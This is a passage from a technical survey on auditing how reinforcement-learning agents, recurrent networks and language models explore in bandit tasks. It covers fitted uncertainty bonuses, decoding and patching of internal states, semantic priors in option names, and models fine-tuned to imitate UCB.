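where $\bar\beta$ is a fixed threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. To explore, it goes to the least-tried action by a route that it has learned separately. Learning the route requires only seeing where it has been, so hidden rewards don't interfere.

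The experiments used small grid worlds with several ways of hiding rewards, with 100 runs for each combination. The new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs, while greedy optimism, a UCB bonus and a count bonus often settled on worse ones, especially when seeing rewards carried a penalty. In one run of a task with a button, the new method tried every action in every state at least 374 times, while the other methods left some actions untried when the rewards were visible.

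The agent in the corridor takes the near coin every time, as would an agent that had compared the coins and preferred the near one. An auditor who looked only at their choices could easily confuse the two, but could tell them apart from a log of the rewards each agent has seen.

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a bonus for unseen rewards then never fades, so the agent keeps returning to places where it can't reduce its uncertainty. Their agent instead assumes that a reward it has never seen is the worst possible. Since this alone would discourage it from looking, they set aside some episodes for trying to see rewards. In those episodes, an action whose reward the agent has failed to see in $n$ tries earns a bonus of

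$$1-e^{-c/n},$$

plus a general bonus for rarely tried actions. The first bonus is an upper estimate of the chance that another try would reveal the reward, and the constant $c$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $c=3$, it falls from 0.26 after ten failures to 0.03 after a hundred. In the experiments, the number of these episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total, so they became steadily rarer.

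The new agent did better than the 2024 method in 43 of 48 test tasks and about equally well in the other five. In another task, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The 2024 method kept visiting these cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates, while the new agent learned to avoid them. An auditor who fitted the additive formula to the new agent's final choices could interpret this avoidance as a dislike of uncertainty, even though the agent's training had included episodes devoted to seeking out unseen rewards.

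## Recurrent networks trained on bandits: reading exploration from internal states

A neural network with memory can learn to explore from the task's reward, without a bonus for uncertain or novel options, if it is trained on enough bandits. Its code contains no formula for exploration that an auditor could read. But small bandits have a known optimal solution, so the auditor can compute what an ideal agent would believe after each choice and check whether the network's internal states encode the same beliefs.

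### Learning to explore from reward alone

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on two-armed bandits (an arm is an option in a bandit). A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it at every step:

$$s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $s_t$ the new state and $y_t$ the output, which a softmax turns into a probability for each arm. The input consists of the network's last choice, the reward that followed and the trial number.

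In the basic experiment, each arm had a random win rate between 0 and 1, and a game lasted 100 choices. The researchers reset the network's state before each game. Over 20,000 games, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make choices more probable if they were followed by more reward than expected, including later wins in the same game. Trying an unfamiliar arm early may mean missing an immediate win, but if the state keeps the result and later choices depend on it, the try gets credit for the wins that follow, which is impossible on the last choice.

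The credit for exploring also disappears if the network can't use what it learns. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports on a transformer, a network that processes its recent history at each step instead of keeping a state. The transformer learned to explore three-armed bandits without an explicit incentive, but it performed much worse when each bandit lasted only a short time, and it did not learn to explore when its memory was too short.

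Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new games. The networks had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than an agent using the Gittins index. Networks that didn't receive the reward as an input performed at chance. The results are averages over the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so they don't show how a typical run performs. The researchers also encouraged varied choices early in training, but reduced this encouragement to zero by the end.

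In another of their bandits, the best first choice is the arm with the smallest reward. Nine of the eleven arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5. The last arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicates which arm gives 5. Over five choices, starting with this informative arm earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while searching through the other ten arms earns 11. The trained network chose the informative arm once and then kept choosing the best arm.

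The additive formula misdescribes this first choice. The informative arm has the lowest expected value (0.55, against 1.4 for each of the others) and the least uncertainty about its own reward (a standard deviation of 0.29, against 1.2). An auditor who measured uncertainty arm by arm would conclude from first choices that the network avoided both reward and uncertainty, when it chose this arm for information about the others.

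Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained similar networks on bandits with up to 50 arms. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

| Game | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 choices | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

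The network could slightly outperform the Gittins index in the shorter games because the index is optimal only for endless games with discounted rewards, as *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out. In the longest game, the network fell well short of the index. When Duan and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins agent's choices, it matched that agent's reward, so the network was capable of a better policy than reward training had found.

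### Translating the network's state into wins and losses

With two independent win-or-lose arms, an optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses of each arm. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks keep equivalent information. The researchers trained ten LSTMs, each with a state of 512 numbers, on each of four two-armed bandit tasks, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with normally distributed ones. Each game had 20 choices, and the discount factor was 0.95.

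They first compared behaviour. Several policies can be optimal in the same bandit, since it makes no difference which of two identical arms an agent tries first. The researchers therefore compared rewards instead of choices:

$$d=\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(r_t^{\text{opt}}-r_t^{\text{net}}\right)\right|.$$

$K$ is the number of games, and the two rewards are the Gittins agent's and the network's. Over 500 games, the difference was almost zero.

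To compare internal states, the researchers let the trained network play and fed its choices and rewards to the optimal agent, so that both agents had a state for the same history. They reduced the 512 numbers in the network's state to the four combinations that varied most, which kept 96% of the variation in the basic win-or-lose task. They then trained a second, smaller network on 500 games to translate these four numbers into the optimal agent's counts, and tested it on 500 others.

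The translation has two scores. State dissimilarity is the average squared error of the translated state. Output dissimilarity measures whether the translated state leads to equally good choices. To compute it, the researchers gave the translated state to the optimal agent and compared that agent's expected reward with the original network's. They also ran the test in reverse, translating counts into a network state and letting the network choose from there. If both scores are low in both directions, the two agents perform equivalent computations.

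Translation from the network to the counts worked well on both measures. When the counts were translated into network states, the network's choices from those states were sometimes clearly worse. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network also stores details an optimal agent would discard, such as the order of wins and losses. A 20-choice game has about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible combinations of counts. If the network has different states for "win, then loss" and "loss, then win", the counts can't determine which state to restore.

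The good translation from network to counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because untrained networks often had a state dissimilarity about as low. A large network with random weights is likely to end up in a different state after every history, so its state effectively records the game, and the translator can learn to count the wins and losses in that record. The four most variable combinations don't distinguish trained from untrained networks either, since they already kept 97% of the variation before training. An auditor who uses this method also needs to run it on an untrained copy of the network, and to check the quality of the choices as well as the accuracy of the translation.

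### What predictive training changes

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison with a different kind of training. Its networks had 256 recurrent units followed by a narrow layer, which had eight units for the two-armed bandit. In the standard agent, reward trained the whole network. In the predictive agent, the recurrent units and narrow layer learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network learned to choose actions based on the narrow layer's output.

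Both agents came close to the optimal reward in a two-armed bandit of 40 choices, but their internal states differed. The table shows state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100:

| Layer | Direction of translation | Standard agent | Predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Network to optimal belief | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Recurrent | Optimal belief to network | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Narrow | Network to optimal belief | 5.4 | 1.8 |
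| Narrow | Optimal belief to network | 5.4 | 0.8 |

The standard agent's recurrent state contains the counts, along with much that can't be reconstructed from them. Predictive training produced a compact version of the belief in the narrow layer. The layer's size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the standard agent had a layer of the same size. The extra information remained in the recurrent layer, where the reverse error nearly doubled. But in two other bandits, whose arms switched between good and bad odds, predictive training roughly halved the reverse error in the recurrent layer as well.

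The difference affected behaviour in a version of the bandit with the informative arm. Wang and colleagues gave their network a separate input for each possible reward, whereas Kuo and colleagues supplied the reward as a single number, which made the arm's information harder to use. The standard agent learned to take the informative arm first but didn't consistently act on what it revealed, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. An auditor who recorded only whether each agent sought the information would have rated them equally.

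A developer could use predictive training to make an agent easier to audit, though training took 30–40% longer in this study. This training doesn't help interpret an existing agent, because the predictive agent is a different network and may have learned a different policy.

### Equal reward, different exploration

Reward is a poor measure of how an agent explores when exploring barely changes the total. In the earlier example with a known 60% option and three choices left, an agent that tries the unknown option first wins 1.783 times on average, and one that never tries it wins 1.800 times. These two agents make opposite first choices in every game, yet an auditor would need more than 20,000 games from each to expect their average rewards to differ by two standard errors. In Duan and colleagues' shortest game, a greedy policy earned 6.6 and the trained network earned 6.7.

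Mikulik and colleagues' measure also averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so losses in some games can cancel gains in others. They scored the output of translated states by reward too, so that test would not detect any change in exploration that leaves reward unchanged.

Studies of bandits with drifting payoffs show how far behaviour can differ at similar regret. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, compared LSTMs with 31 people on a four-armed bandit of 300 choices. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, then varied the number of units in the network, training 30 networks of each size. They fitted a softmax rule that adds to an arm's mean payoff a bonus for the standard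 deviation of the belief and a term for habit:

| | Average regret | Choices that switched arm | Fitted uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with 48 units | 1,394 | 15% | No evidence of a positive bonus |
| Networks with 576 units | 1,209 | 12.9% | 0.80 |
| People | 1,390 | 29% | 1.48 |

The smallest networks had almost the same average regret as people but switched arms half as often. The fitted bonus increased strongly with network size, although the evidence that size affected regret was inconclusive. An auditor who tested only one small network could wrongly conclude that recurrent networks in general don't use directed exploration.

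The model needs the habit term because, as in the human experiments, repeating earlier choices can look like avoiding uncertainty. The largest networks switched less than the smallest but had a higher bonus, which is possible because the habit term accounts for much of the repetition.

### From decoding to causal tests

Decoding uncertainty from a network's state doesn't show that its choices depend on uncertainty. If a greedy agent stores wins and losses to calculate each arm's mean, a decoder could recover the variance exactly from the same information, even though the agent never uses it. Likewise, Wang and colleagues gave their networks the trial number, so a decoder might recover the number of remaining choices even if the policy ignores it.

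A causal test changes the state and observes what happens to the choice. One method, activation patching, copies part of the state from one run into another. Suppose an auditor prepares two histories of twelve choices. In the first, arm A has won 6 of 12 and arm B is untried. In the second, A has won 1 of 2 and B has won 5 of 10. All the means are 0.5, but B is much more uncertain after the first history. If the network picks B 70% of the time after the first history and 40% after the second, the auditor can copy the part of the state thought to represent uncertainty from the first run into the second. If B's share rises to 60%, the patch has recovered

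$$\frac{0.60-0.40}{0.70-0.40}=0.67$$

of the difference.

Both histories have the same length because otherwise the patch might copy the trial number along with the uncertainty. But the patch could still copy novelty, since B is also untried in the first history. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such correlated variables among the main risks of patching, along with artificial states the network never reaches in normal use and multiple mechanisms producing the same behaviour. It recommends control patches of unrelated states. In the bandit, an auditor could copy an equally large part of the state that shouldn't affect the choice and check that B's share stays near 40%.

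Mikulik and colleagues' reverse translation comes close to a causal test. They put a state built from the counts into the network, set the rest of the state to its average and measured how well the network chose. Its choices were worse, which suggests either that it relied on more than the counts or that the artificial state disrupted it. The test also replaced the whole belief at once, so it can't show whether uncertainty affected choices separately from expected value.

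Researchers have made more targeted edits in other tasks. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers could decode the network's future actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing the corresponding part of its state changed its later actions. This is good evidence that the network used a stored plan, but it doesn't show that such a network uses uncertainty to explore. Even when researchers can decode an agent's internal state, editing that state may not control its behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), targeted edits to language-model agents rarely produced the intended action.

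A network may use information even if editing that information in its internal state doesn't change its choices. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the states of trained recurrent policies settled into repeating cycles and returned to them after a disturbance. A small edit could therefore fade before it affected later choices. An auditor should measure the next choice as well as later ones, and try edits of different sizes.

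### When the auditor assumes the wrong beliefs

Fitting an exploration bonus requires a model of what the agent believes, and that model may be wrong. In some of Wang and colleagues' bandits, one arm gives a reward with probability $p$ and the other with probability 1 − $p$. Suppose the first arm has given a reward on 6 of 10 pulls and the second is untried. An agent that has learned this link can count a reward on one arm as a loss on the other. If every value of $p$ was equally likely at the start, its belief about $p$ is now Beta(7,5).

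The agent therefore values the first arm at 7/12 = 0.583 and the second at 5/12 = 0.417. Both beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.137. The agent would learn nothing from the second arm that it couldn't learn from the first, so it should choose the first arm however many choices remain.

An auditor who assumes independent arms would give the second arm a Beta(1,1) belief, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the agent uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, it picks the first arm 84% of the time. On the auditor's values, the same softmax predicts only 70%. With the weight on expected value at 10 (one divided by the temperature), the weight $b$ on uncertainty that makes up the difference satisfies

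$$10\times0.083+b\,(0.137-0.289)=1.67,\qquad b\approx-5.5.$$

The auditor would report a strong aversion to uncertainty in an agent that has none.

This result holds only if the auditor estimated the weight of 10 from other choices. That is plausible, because the two sets of beliefs nearly agree once the agent has tried both arms equally often. If the arms have won 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, their values differ by 0.18 for the agent and 0.17 for the auditor. But if the auditor used only choices that involved an untried arm, a weight of 20 on expected value and none on uncertainty would fit just as well. The auditor would then correctly find no aversion but overestimate how closely the agent's choices follow value.

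Decoding might not reveal the mistake. A powerful decoder can count the first arm's wins and return whichever value the auditor trained it to predict for the second arm, 0.417 or 0.5. Training records are more useful because they contain the rule that generated the bandits, though the agent may not have learned that rule fully. Without those records, the auditor can fit both belief models and compare their predictions in games where the agent has tried the arms unequally.

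The same problem can arise with drifting payoffs. Flimm and colleagues assumed that every network tracked the arms using the same type of Bayesian learner, with fixed values for how fast the payoffs drift and the level they return to. If a network's estimates reflected different assumptions about the drift, its uncertainty about each arm would differ too, so its fitted bonus could be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a related mismatch when they fitted a standard learning rule to a network's choices in a bandit with changing odds. Adding a term for unexplained choices improved the fit, which suggested that the network wasn't using exactly that rule.

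### Test bandits unlike the training bandits

A network's way of exploring can suit the bandits it was trained on and fail on others. If the agent trained on linked arms plays a bandit with independent arms, and the first arm wins 6 of 10 pulls, the agent estimates the second arm's win rate at 0.417 and doesn't try it. But if each arm's win rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the second arm is better 42% of the time, so a policy that explored perfectly in training can now miss the better arm.

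Wang and colleagues trained and tested networks on different combinations of bandits. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on them. Networks trained on independent arms also did worse on linked arms than those trained on linked arms, because they hadn't learned to use one arm's results to judge the other.

Among linked bandits, networks trained with win rates of 25% and 75% did about as well on the harder bandit, with rates of 40% and 60%, as networks trained on that bandit. Networks trained on the harder bandit did relatively poorly on the easier ones, so good results in a difficult test don't guarantee good results in a simpler one.

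Game length and changing odds can also matter. Mikulik and colleagues' networks still played well when games lasted 30 choices instead of the 20 used in training. Tuzsus and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on fixed odds could handle drifting odds only if their internal computations included random noise.

Kuo and colleagues tested how agents handle a change in the reliability of information. In their task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger, which may move between steps, at a penalty of 1 point. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agents trained with sounds that indicated the tiger's location correctly 70% of the time, then played with sounds that were correct 80% of the time. The predictive agent scored −15.9 on average, close to optimal,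 and the standard agent scored −25.6. But the standard agent had already fallen short of the optimum in training, so some of the gap may come from poor learning rather than poor transfer.

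## Language models choosing between named options

The recurrent networks in the previous section received each choice and reward as numbers. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, receives them in words, so the names of the options and the description of the task become part of what it observes. A program runs the model as a bandit agent by writing a prompt that explains the task and lists the choices and rewards so far. The program then finds the name of an option in the model's reply, draws a reward for that option, and adds the choice and reward to the next prompt. The model's weights don't change during the game, so it can learn about the options only from the text.

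The format of the history in the prompt can affect how much a language model explores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-32B either a raw list of past choices and rewards or a summary with the number of tries and average reward for each option. In games of ten choices among three options named with random strings, the model tried an average of 2.2 options with the list and all three with the summary. An audit result therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt.

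### Comparing language models with people

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two bandit tasks that psychologists had already used with people. In the first, 45 people had chosen ten times between two slot machines with fixed average payoffs. In the second, 31 people had chosen 300 times among four machines with drifting payoffs.

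The models were GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues report that the runs took place from March to August 2025, and the results apply only to the versions used.

The researchers tested how reasoning step by step before choosing affects a model. They told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and V3 either to answer with just a number or to think out loud first. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they kept the prompt the same and changed the setting for built-in reasoning. They could not make this comparison for R1 because it always reasons.

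To estimate exploration, they calculated what an ideal learner would believe about each machine and fitted a softmax rule to the choices:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\beta(Q_k+\varphi S_k+\rho R_k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta(Q_i+\varphi S_i+\rho R_i)}}.$$

$Q_k$ and $S_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the belief about machine $k$, and $R_k$ is 1 if the agent chose that machine last time and 0 otherwise. A lower β makes choices more random. φ is the uncertainty bonus, and ρ is the preference for repeating a choice. For the two-armed bandit, Zhang and colleagues also fitted the probit regression from the safe-risky task.

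The table shows the bonus and the regret in the two-armed bandit. For o3-mini, it compares the low and high reasoning settings.

| | Bonus φ, no or low reasoning | Bonus φ, with reasoning | Regret, no or low reasoning | Regret, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 0.11 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 1.67 | 11.0 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 2.55 | 10.9 | 16.6 |
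| o3-mini | 1.20 | 2.56 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 1.10 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

People had a bonus of 1.08 and a regret of 11.3. Reasoning raised the bonus and made choices less random in all five models, but it raised the regret of three of them. A likely reason is that trying the worse machine once loses 11.3 points on average, and a game of ten choices leaves little time to earn that back. An agent can save points by not trying the second machine when the first one gives high rewards.

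In the four-armed bandit, reasoning lowered every model's regret. Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret fell from 3,686 to 1,504, about the same as people's 1,509. Yet the fitted bonus was negative for every model, with or without reasoning, ranging from −2.5 to −10.5, compared with 0.88 for people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively in this task.

A check in the same paper makes this conclusion doubtful. A UCB agent, which adds a bonus for uncertainty by design, had a fitted φ of 1.4 in the two-armed bandit but −10.0 in the four-armed one. The likely cause is that the ideal learner accounts for the drift in payoffs, while the UCB agent assumes that payoffs are stable. The ideal learner's standard deviation for a neglected machine grows from about 2 points just after a try to more than 8 after fifty rounds without one. The UCB agent's bonus for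 a neglected machine grows by only about 4% between rounds 100 and 150, so it ignores machines that the ideal learner rates as very uncertain. The language models may have assumed stable payoffs too, since the prompt mentioned only "uncertain rewards over time".

The fit can also produce a nonzero bonus for an agent that has none. Epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty, so its φ should be zero. In a two-armed bandit of 300 choices, Zhang and colleagues estimated φ as −4.5 for an agent with ε = 0.1 and 27 for one with ε = 0.9. The second estimate is so large partly because φ is a ratio with β in the denominator, and β is close to zero when choices are nearly random.

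Language models have their own temperature setting, which controls how randomly they pick each word. Zhang and colleagues varied it for the three models without built-in reasoning and found no systematic change in the fitted values. If word-picking caused most of the randomness in the choices, a lower temperature should have made the choices less random. Much of the randomness may instead come from a dependence on the history that the softmax rule leaves out.

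### Gathering evidence and using it

A bandit score mixes how well an agent gathers evidence with how well it uses that evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a different task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then names the button that favours red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round.

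Suppose a perfect player would name the right button in 68% of games, perfect inference from the evidence an agent collected would name it in 60%, and the agent names it in 50%. The agent then loses 8 percentage points through poor sampling and 10 through poor inference.

The 46 people who completed the experiment answered correctly about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. In eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, higher effort reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model sampled worse, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the 36 test conditions. Writing more about sampling didn't close the gap. At high effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling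 round and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

An auditor who counted how often each button was pressed would mistake the best sampling strategy in this task for exploitation. After one red from button A, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the best next step is to press A again, even though no other button has been tried. A bonus for rarely tried options, fitted to the choices of a player who gathered evidence perfectly, would be negative.

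### When the name of an option suggests its reward

In the bandits described so far, the option names carried no information. In practice, options usually have meaningful names, and a language model has learned from its training text which names tend to go with good outcomes. Austin and colleagues call these associations semantic priors and built the semantic bandit to measure their effect.

The agent chooses ten times among three options that pay around 75, 50 and 25. In one version, the names are random strings such as "f4tjo5". In others, they are explicit ranks ("Highest Reward"), adjectives such as "excellent" and "awful", or descriptions that require knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for fields on a farm. The names are helpful if the best-sounding one belongs to the best option. The researchers make them misleading by swapping the names of the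 best and worst options.

A study published in August 2026 tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table gives regret in a clothing recommendation task. An item's name is helpful if the item that suits the customer's weather gives the highest reward. Regret is 0 for an agent that always takes the best option and 1 for one that always takes the worst. Rewards had no outcome noise, so trying an option once revealed its reward.

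| | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Clothes, helpful | Clothes, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

An agent that tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 25 + 50 points out of a possible 500, a regret of 0.15. An agent with a lower average regret must have skipped an option in at least some games. With ranks as names, Qwen tried on average only 1.2 of the three options when the names were helpful and 1.3 when they were misleading. Although it explored about as little in both cases, its regret was almost the lowest possible with helpful names and almost the highest possible with misleading ones.

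If a model relies on the name "Highest Reward", a payoff of 25 doesn't show that the name is wrong, because the other options could pay even less. The model can discover the mistake only by trying them. Names can be useful evidence, since productive grassland usually does yield more than desert, but a model is at fault if it never checks them.

The options' names don't fully explain the models' choices. OLMo tried only 1.2 options in the clothing task even when the names were random strings, and its regret of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 expected from an agent that picks an option blindly and stays with it. Gemini explored more than Qwen and OLMo, but it could reason at any length, while Austin and colleagues limited the other two to 150 tokens of reasoning. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

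The models also explored more when rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75 and leaves the differences unchanged, but OLMo's regret with misleading ranks in the clothing task fell from 1.00 to 0.38. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models compare rewards with a scale learned from their training text. A greedy agent that starts with an estimate of 0 for every option would behave similarly, staying with the first option if its reward was 25 but trying another if it was −25.

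Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. When the prompt described the task as a bandit, Qwen's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.79 to 0.47 after a warning that names could mislead, and to 0.25 with an added instruction to explore. With helpful ranks, the same two changes raised its regret from 0.00 to 0.07 and then to 0.17. The instruction also changes what an audit measures, because the model no longer has to decide whether to explore.

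### The term missing from the regression

At the first choice of a semantic bandit, all three options have the same expected value, uncertainty and novelty as an auditor would normally calculate them. The additive formula therefore gives each option a probability of one third, whatever its weights. A model that nearly always starts with "Highest Reward" must be using something else. For two options, the log-odds need a fourth term:

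$$\ln\frac{P(1)}{P(2)}=a\,\Delta V+b\,\Delta U+c\,\Delta N+d\,\Delta L,$$

where $\Delta V$, $\Delta U$ and $\Delta N$ are the differences in value, uncertainty and novelty, and $\Delta L$ is the difference in how good the names sound.

Leaving out the term for names can distort the other estimates. Suppose an agent has tried "Highest Reward" several times and "Lowest Reward" never. The auditor calculates the same expected value for both and one unit more uncertainty for the untried option. Both names are equally familiar from earlier games. Uncertainty doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the name "Highest Reward" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing that option, so the agent picks it 82% of the time. A regression without the term for names would give $b=-1.5$, which would wrongly suggest a clear aversion to uncertainty.

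The auditor can expose the error by swapping the two names and keeping the rest of the history the same. The agent now picks the untried option 82% of the time, because that option has the better name, and the regression gives $b=+1.5$. An agent that avoided uncertainty would still choose the option it had tried. The auditor can also replace the names with random strings to see what the agent does when the names carry no information. This control should use many strings and shuffle the order of the options, in case the agent prefers a particular string or position.

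Shuffling names between games balances them only at the first choice. If the agent then plays freely, it tries the better-sounding option more often, so good names and low uncertainty soon occur together again. The auditor can avoid this by writing the history instead of letting the agent produce it, much as the Horizon Task fixes the first four choices. This is easy with a language model because the history is just text. In their test of positive and negative rewards, Austin and colleagues set the first choice and its reward, then recorded what the model chose next.

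They measured regret and the number of options tried, but did not fit a regression to the choices. They cite Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) as an example of fitting a model that separates the effect of semantic priors from directed exploration, random exploration and repetition.

### Models trained on bandits

Developers can also train a language model on bandits, as others did with recurrent networks. In *When Greedy Wins* (September 2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, on bandits with five options. Some copies learned from the bandit's rewards, some earned a reward of 1 whenever they made the choice that UCB would have made, and some imitated written examples of the UCB calculation.

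The table shows how the 7B model played 64 games of 300 choices, six times as long as the games in training:

| | Average reward | Chose the best option | Chose the option with the highest average so far | Never chose the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9.4% |
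| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Greedy policy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |

Training improved the average reward, but mainly by teaching the model to exploit better. The copy trained to match UCB chose greedily 97% of the time, and in 6 of the 64 games it permanently stopped choosing the best option. The untrained model never did that, but this doesn't make it a good explorer, because its choices were so inconsistent that it was bound to return to every option occasionally.

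Lower regret is therefore not evidence of better exploration. The greedy policy in the table earned slightly more than Thompson sampling, although it abandoned the best option in a quarter of its games. It made up for the reward it lost in those games by not trying poor options. Over a longer horizon, Thompson sampling should earn more, because regret keeps growing in games where the agent has abandoned the best option.

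The model's written reasoning shows how it could copy UCB and still explore less. In 98% of its replies, the copy trained to match UCB mentioned this rule:

$$\text{average reward}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_i+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried option $i$. UCB has $\ln t$ in place of $\ln(n_i+1)$, where $t$ is the total number of rounds. With $C=0.5$, UCB's bonus for an option tried twice grows from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so UCB eventually returns to an option that was unlucky at first. Under the learned rule, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent tries the option again, which may never happen.

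The training reward did little to discourage this, because UCB itself chose the option with the highest average 95% of the time and a student could earn most of the reward by being greedy. Chen and colleagues checked the written rule against the model's choices and found that it predicted them better than the true UCB formula did. This check matters because a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its choice. The model still often miscalculated, and when it departed from the rule, it chose greedily more than 86% of the time.

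Calculation errors can also look like exploration. One copy learned to write out the UCB calculation for win-or-lose bandits, where rewards are never negative. In bandits with negative rewards, it made systematic errors and often made choices that didn't follow from its results. An auditor who fitted a softmax rule to these choices would probably report more random exploration.

The last column counts 6 games for the student and 3 for its teacher, UCB, which is too few to show that the student abandons good options more often. There is much stronger evidence that training made the model greedier. Research from April 2026 found that language models can learn to limit their own exploration during training, so a model's behaviour in a test may not show how it explored in training.

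### Early commitment to one partner

An average can hide exploration failures even when the auditor looks at choices instead of rewards. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had a language model send arithmetic questions to one of two partners. Partner A answered correctly 60% of the time and partner B 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each partner and how well that partner had done. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds.

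In most of its runs, each of the three models chose A either almost every time or almost never. The models settled on a partner within the first few rounds and rarely switched afterward. A UCB agent chose A in most rounds but still chose B occasionally.

Suppose a model asks only A in 18 of 30 runs and only B in the other 12, so it chooses A 60% of the time on average. An agent that picks A with probability 0.6 in every round has the same average and the same expected regret, but it keeps testing both partners. The number of times A is chosen varies much more between runs for the model, with a standard deviation of about 24, compared with 3.5 for the agent. An auditor should therefore plot each run separately and count how often the agent being audited switches.

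Ending up with the worse partner, B, is weak evidence of poor exploration because the partners are hard to tell apart. Even an agent that asked each of them 25 questions would see B ahead about a fifth of the time. How early the models stopped exploring is better evidence. The results also don't show why a run settles on a particular partner. Swapping the names or the order would change the model's choice if it prefers the name A or the partner listed first, but should make no difference if the choice depends on early luck.

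Choi and colleagues also studied larger groups in which agents revise their answers after consulting each other. Prompting the agents to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing partners at random. In their method, a UCB rule chooses the partners instead of the language model. This also makes auditing easier, because auditors can read the exploration bonus directly from the formula.

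### Looking for uncertainty inside the model

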